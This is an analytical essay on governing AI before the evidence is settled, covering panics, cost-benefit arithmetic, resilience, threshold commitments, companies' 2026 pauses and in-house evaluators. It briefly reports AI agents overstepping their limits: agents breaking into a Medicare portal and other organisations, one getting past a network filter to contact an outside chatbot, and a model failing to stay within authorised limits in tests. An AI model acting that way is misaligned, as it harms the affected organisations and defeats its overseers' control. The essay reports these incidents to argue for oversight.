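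Rivalry within a party can also cause delay. Some Democrats due to lead House committees lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. When a problem involves health, trade, defence and employment, almost every committee has some authority to protect.

Alarm can also lead a country to race its rivals. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. The alarm had led the United States to fund science teaching and space exploration, but also to build a much larger nuclear arsenal than the evidence justified.

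The same thing seems to be happening in 2026. Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. A year of accidents helped bring it about, but it is partly meant to speed up AI development. Its stated purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", though it must also report on the technology's risks within 120 days. Another order required officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House said would capture the technology's promise.

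Congress was most united about China. A scandal at Nvidia in November drew attention to how the government had policed chip sales, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding stricter export controls to the annual defence bill. Such controls could give American companies a longer lead, which would make a slowdown easier to accept. But they could also convince China that it has to race, and they place no obligations on developers in the United States.

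Some companies gain from alarm about AI. A developer that calls its next model dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful, and costly rules can keep out small rivals. Under the accord, the large companies will meet to write their own standards. These incentives are a reason to examine who would bear the cost of a proposed rule, which is easier to establish than motives. California's law, for instance, places its main duties on large developers, so it does little to protect them from start-ups. OpenAI also opposed that law before asking the state to strengthen it, which doesn't fit the idea that big companies always want regulation.

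### Panics and false alarms

Worry about a new technology is often misplaced. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared some of them to alcoholics. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, places her work in a pattern that has since repeated with television, computer games and social media.

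Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages. First, people become worried about a technology that is spreading quickly, especially among children. Second, politicians take up the worry but ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike any before it. Fourth, their results come too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about a newer technology. During the panic about television violence, an American task force said television contributed to violent behaviour, although important earlier research had found that it did not make children more aggressive.

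*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies a similar idea to AI. People once feared that portable cameras threatened privacy, and the paper suggests that at least some present concerns about AI will also fade as the technology becomes familiar. Familiarity does seem to reduce concern. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

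This warning is useful for judging claims that chatbots are ruining a generation, but much less useful for judging the danger of agents that break into computers. Orben's examples are about how children spend their free time, where harm is hard to measure and easy to confuse with the effects of other social changes, whereas investigators of the July attack had records of what the agents did. The people raising the alarm are also different, since more than 1,300 of those who asked for the means to slow AI down work for the companies that build it.

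A list of past panics is also a biased sample, because people stop calling a warning a panic once it turns out to be right. Histories of technology panics do not include the early warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs. And when concern does fade, the technology may have become safer. Cars worry people less than they once did partly because earlier concern led to seat belts, driving tests and speed limits.

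Orben's account of slow science may be more relevant to AI than her account of exaggerated fear. A study of one model's behavior can take a year to appear, and by then the company has replaced the model. Governments that leave the problem to researchers and wait for an answer could therefore repeat the cycle even if the danger is real.

False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. The vaccine gave a small number of them a paralysing illness, and the programme ended in embarrassment. False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms.

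But a warning can be right to give even if nothing happens. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm × damage it would prevent > cost of the precaution

If an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $1 billion of damage, spending $50 million to prevent it is worthwhile because the expected saving is $100 million. But nine times out of ten, the money will look wasted. People who judge the decision by its outcome will usually draw the wrong lesson, as some may have done with the Year 2000 problem.

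The formula doesn't justify every precaution, because it has to count the benefits given up and, if the warning proves wrong, the loss of some public trust in the next one. How much trust is lost depends on how people word their warnings. If no disaster has happened by 2031, someone who gave it a 10% chance by 2030 can still be believed, unlike someone who called it certain. The tornado forecasters also issue so many warnings that anybody can work out how often they are right. Nobody can check warnings of an AI catastrophe this way, because a catastrophe would have to happen only once.

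## What can be done before the evidence is settled?

Some precautions against AI's dangers are worth taking before anyone knows how serious the dangers are, but a hurried step can make things worse. Essays about a neglected problem usually close with a call to action, such as signing a petition. Karnofsky decided against one in *Call to Vigilance*, the end of his 2021 series, because he saw too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm. He asked readers to take any step that looked good in almost every scenario, and otherwise to put themselves "in a better position to take important actions when the time comes".

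People could prepare by learning about AI and related areas of science, policy and national security, moving towards a more relevant career, or getting to know others with the same concerns. Karnofsky asked readers to fill in a form describing their skills, because he expected that just knowing who was available would be a major challenge later.

An outsider can't easily distinguish vigilance from doing nothing. Getting into position can also do harm, because someone who joins an AI company to be useful later may speed up its work now. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Robert Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that AI progress would slow slightly if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but he thinks their departure would do more harm than good because the remaining companies would care less about safety.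 Critics of Anthropic think its efforts to stay at the front encourage racing, which could cancel out the benefit of its safety research.

### Does the advice to wait still fit?

When Karnofsky began a second series, he acknowledged in *Implications of The Most Important Century* that the first had said relatively little about what people could do at the time. The new series was more specific. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) recommended research on keeping AI under control, much stronger security, and shared standards for recognising a dangerous model. He also wanted companies to avoid hype, choose a legal structure that lets directors put safety before profit, and warn investors in advance that directors might do so.

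Some of that advice is out of date. In 2023 Karnofsky generally did not want AI companies to urge governments to pay more attention to AI, and he told a reader that involving governments too early had big downsides. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was publicly asking governments to cooperate on a slower pace, and the head of OpenAI agreed.

By 2025 Karnofsky saw plenty of useful projects, and he told Wiblin that people with almost any skills could help. The incidents of 2026 strengthened this point. A company whose agents have broken into other organisations doesn't need more evidence before monitoring them properly, and a government that learned of an intrusion 84 days late has good reason to require earlier reports.

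Waiting still makes sense for people who have no particular influence over AI and no obvious project to join. But they may have less time than Karnofsky's wording suggests. Someone who needs five years to retrain as a security engineer has to start five years before the skill is needed, which may be well before the evidence is clear.

### When waiting is too late

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for governments and companies. They should prepare before the evidence is clear if

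time to decide + time to build > time between clear warning and harm

Suppose a government needs a year to fund a testing institute and another two to hire staff and arrange access to AI models. If it waits for clear evidence of danger before starting, and that evidence arrives 18 months before the harm, the institute will open 18 months after the harm. The government could safely wait for the same evidence before starting on a measure that takes two months to arrange.

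A warning may leave little time to act. In Australia, experts reported serious gaps in the country's law ten months before an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. A new law that took longer than that to write and pass would have come too late, even if the government had started work on the day of the report.

Winter and Bullock (2026) base the strategy in *Radical Optionality* on these delays. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but build up the staff, information and legal powers to write good rules quickly if needed. In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock discusses measures including incident reports, model tests, security standards and more technical hiring.

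They argue against writing detailed rules immediately because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed a law to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. Rules are also hard to remove once organisations have adapted to them. Expertise is easier to redirect, since a government specialist who tests one kind of model can learn to test another.

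Some slow tasks can still wait under the timing rule. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching harder for new drugs without AI has limited value, because AI will soon overtake the effort. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

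Some decisions are urgent because nobody can reverse them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that a developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards cheaply. A government that waits for proof that such a model is dangerous could then have no way to withdraw it.

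A timetable set for other reasons can also force an early decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted for nearly 60 years, so the next could still apply when AI makes it practical to use resources beyond Earth. Negotiators who want a clause on using those resources need to propose it soon, even if the technology seems distant.

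### How much is preparation worth?

The rule that a precaution should cost less than the loss it prevents on average can also suggest a budget for AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a loss of $10 trillion, and that some programme of preparation would reduce the expected loss by 5%. The most it would be worth spending is

10% × $10 trillion × 5% = $50 billion

That would pay for a great deal of preparation. But all three inputs are guesses, and other guesses give very different answers:

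| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Effect of preparing | Most worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 trillion | Cuts it by 5% | $50 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | Cuts it by 5% | $5 billion |
| 10% | $10 trillion | Cuts it by 0.5% | $5 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | Cuts it by 0.5% | $50 million |
| 10% | $10 trillion | Raises it by 1% | Nothing, as it does $10 billion of harm |

The first and fourth rows differ a thousandfold, although a sensible person could defend either. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no such record or fixed rules, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor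 add that nobody can be sure whether some policies would reduce the danger or increase it, as in the table's last row.

These objections are strong reasons not to use the formula to choose a budget, but the formula can still separate easy decisions from hard ones. A $30 million testing institute is worthwhile in each of the first four rows, so people who disagree about the danger can agree to fund it. A $10 billion programme is worthwhile only in the first row, so its supporters need much better evidence for their guesses.

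Winter and Bullock go much further and say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they argue, the remaining 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion measure to return a thousand times its cost on average, the benefit when it works would have to be

$1 billion × 1,000 ÷ 5% = $20 trillion

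A single measure is unlikely to make that much difference, even to an event as big as the industrial revolution. The argument for acting before the evidence is settled is convincing for cheap measures but not for unlimited spending, because the money and political effort could also go to preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

### What is useful even if change is slow?

A measure can be judged without guessing how likely fast change is, by comparing its drawbacks if change is slow with its benefits if change is fast. Several proposals look reasonable whether AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it will, or takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

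| Proposal | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hire experts and let officials use strong AI | Some unnecessary salaries, but better services | Officials understand what is happening sooner |
| Put independent evaluators inside AI companies | Salaries, staff time and a risk of leaks | An outsider may notice trouble during training |
| Make commitments that depend on a threshold | The cost of the tests | Companies have already agreed what to do |
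| Rehearse emergencies | A few days of officials' time | Fewer improvised decisions |
| Make society more resilient | Little waste, as hackers and diseases exist anyway | Less damage, though it may not stop a hostile superintelligence |
| Start the acceleration earlier | Extra risk for little benefit | Possibly a slower, more manageable peak |

Helping governments use AI well is among the easiest proposals to defend. When MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the strongest publicly available models. The paper recommends that governments fix this, pay technical experts more, and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to use AI, but warn against haste. New York City introduced a chatbot that told businesses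 to break the law, and mistakes like that can lose a government the trust it would need in an emergency.

Rehearsals also take little time. In 2023 Karnofsky listed questions that AI companies should discuss in advance, including when they would stop training stronger models and whom they would notify if a model seemed dangerous. Three years later, OpenAI sent its first message about the Medicare intrusion to a generic inbox. An afternoon's rehearsal with the Australian government might have identified a better contact.

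The proposal in the last row of the table is more controversial. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an AI-driven acceleration sooner could spread it over a longer period, because developers would have less computing power to drive it and fewer easy improvements left to make. Karnofsky knew of a similar argument in 2023 but leaned the other way, because he thought safety research, security and standards were all at an early stage and needed more time. This proposal fails the test that the others pass, because if change would otherwise have been slow, accelerating it would lose that time and gain almost nothing.

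Resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, has the widest support. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three of their four groups of resilience measures "no regret" policies. These protect institutions such as the free press, build expertise inside government, and provide practical defences such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Institute, they add AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. MacAskill and Moorhouse could support nearly all of this.

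Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of measures includes encouraging competition and open-weight models. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues propose that the more capable a model is, the more developers should have to demonstrate its safety before publishing its weights. This would preserve many of the benefits of openness, such as outside research, and the strongest models could still be recalled until developers had tested them.

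Resilience is neglected despite the strong case for it. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow American lawmaking, which a president can bypass by ordering restrictions on a few companies. They also say that restrictions escalate. If rival models catch up within months, a government that relies on keeping dangerous abilities scarce will need to control more and more research. A short restriction while hospitals repair their systems avoids this problem.

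### Do companies keep their commitments?

A threshold commitment, also known as an if-then commitment, is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model turns out to have a particular ability. For example, a company might promise to give only approved testers access to any model that can carry out serious cyber attacks. Until a model has that ability, the company pays only for the tests, so both sceptics and worried people can accept the promise.

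Somebody has to define the threshold and measure it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. That sign would be hard to apply because the result depends on how the work is measured. By Anthropic's figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in 2026, which is above the threshold, but "led" only 26% of its research and development, which is well below it. An independent body would need to choose the measure before anyone knew the result.

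A company can also change its promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

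In the Wiblin interview, Karnofsky had given a reason for such a change. He thinks many developers don't want to slow down regardless of what others do, so if Anthropic stopped, they would welcome the better chance of winning. That may be true, but the change removed the pledge in the situation where people most need it, a close race between companies with dangerous models. In 2023 Karnofsky had recommended that such commitments generally be non-binding because nobody can predict the future in enough detail. That flexibility also means outsiders can't rely on the promise.

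Yet companies did pause some of their work later in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also put a two-week pause on training aimed at deploying its latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

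In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

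These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work for weeks without collapsing. They are much weaker evidence that companies would stop for long, or while a rival pulled ahead. Each company acted after trouble with its own agents, and each decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. On 1 September, OpenAI treated Astra as having crossed its critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold therefore changed who could use those abilities but did not stop the release, which may be the most that a voluntary commitment can achieve in a competitive market.

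Karnofsky would probably be content with partial progress. He told Wiblin about farm animal campaigners who stopped demanding bans and instead asked companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and he thinks perhaps half the pledges, maybe more, have held. He wants people to find equally cheap AI safety measures. The comparison is useful but limited, because a broken egg pledge leaves hens no worse off than before, while one broken promise about a sufficiently dangerous model could undo the benefit of all the others.

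### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders would trust such promises more easily if they could check them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

The incidents of 2026 make a good case for ongoing evaluation. An inspection just before release would have missed the Medicare intrusion. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack arrived after the damage was done, but an evaluator already in place might have seen the warning signs that OpenAI missed in the preceding weeks.

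If AI progress slowed, companies would have paid some unnecessary salaries and taken some risk that secrets would leak. A more serious danger is that the evaluators reassure people without seeing much. They need access to training records, the right to publish without the company's approval, a way to contact the government directly, and protection from being replaced for what they find. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can withdraw any of these rights, just as Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

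### Asking and teaching the public

Antoine Vergne, who organises public consultations, proposes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* that randomly chosen citizens should have binding powers over how organisations use AI. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen this way learn about a subject, question experts and discuss it before making recommendations. An assembly could give governments better information than a poll, since many people have no firm opinion about AI until they are asked about it.

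An experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how discussion affects people's views on AI policy. Using three methods, 746 people helped to divide an imaginary AI safety budget between four priorities. In the first, they joined a written discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

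Participants changed their views significantly each time, but more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them. Most also preferred to take part directly. Participants were more satisfied with direct discussion than with the single AI, and having a representative closed 68% of that gap.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether citizens would agree with one another, because machines played each participant's fellow citizens. A change of view is also not necessarily an improvement. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI and could benefit if governments and companies used agents to consult the public.

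Anthis and colleagues found a problem with such consultations in trials without human participants. When they asked AI agents to write general rules for groups of agents, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers switched to budgets because these force a choice between priorities.

The second problem was unequal influence. In almost 6,000 simulated budget discussions, agents got results closer to their goals if they wrote longer messages or had instructions to cooperate less. Results also depended on which company's model an agent ran on. If a real consultation worked this way, people who knew how to instruct an agent would have more power than those who did not, and everyone would have a reason to make their agent less cooperative.

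Discussion may have more lasting effects than the short texts used in most persuasion experiments. Battiston and colleagues found no detectable effect of the politician's statements after about two months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted a couple of months. The AI could respond to each person's reasons, which a printed statement can't do. But correcting a false belief about the past may be easier than helping someone judge an uncertain future.

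Education has similar appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor include AI literacy among their no-regret policies, and contributors to Imagining the Digital Future want people to learn what AI can do, where it goes wrong and how to challenge it. These are recommendations rather than results. An evaluation would need to test whether a course helps people recognise a model's mistakes and forecast its progress better, and whether they still can a year later. Making students more worried or more enthusiastic would not show that the course had prepared them.

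Even excellent courses would solve only part of the problem. Stefaan Verhulst, a data policy researcher, complains in the same collection that advice about screen time made individuals responsible for resisting products that companies had designed to be hard to resist. Teaching people about AI could shift responsibility to them in the same way. A well-informed patient can question a chatbot's medical advice, but education would not have helped Australians notice an agent inside Medicare, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.
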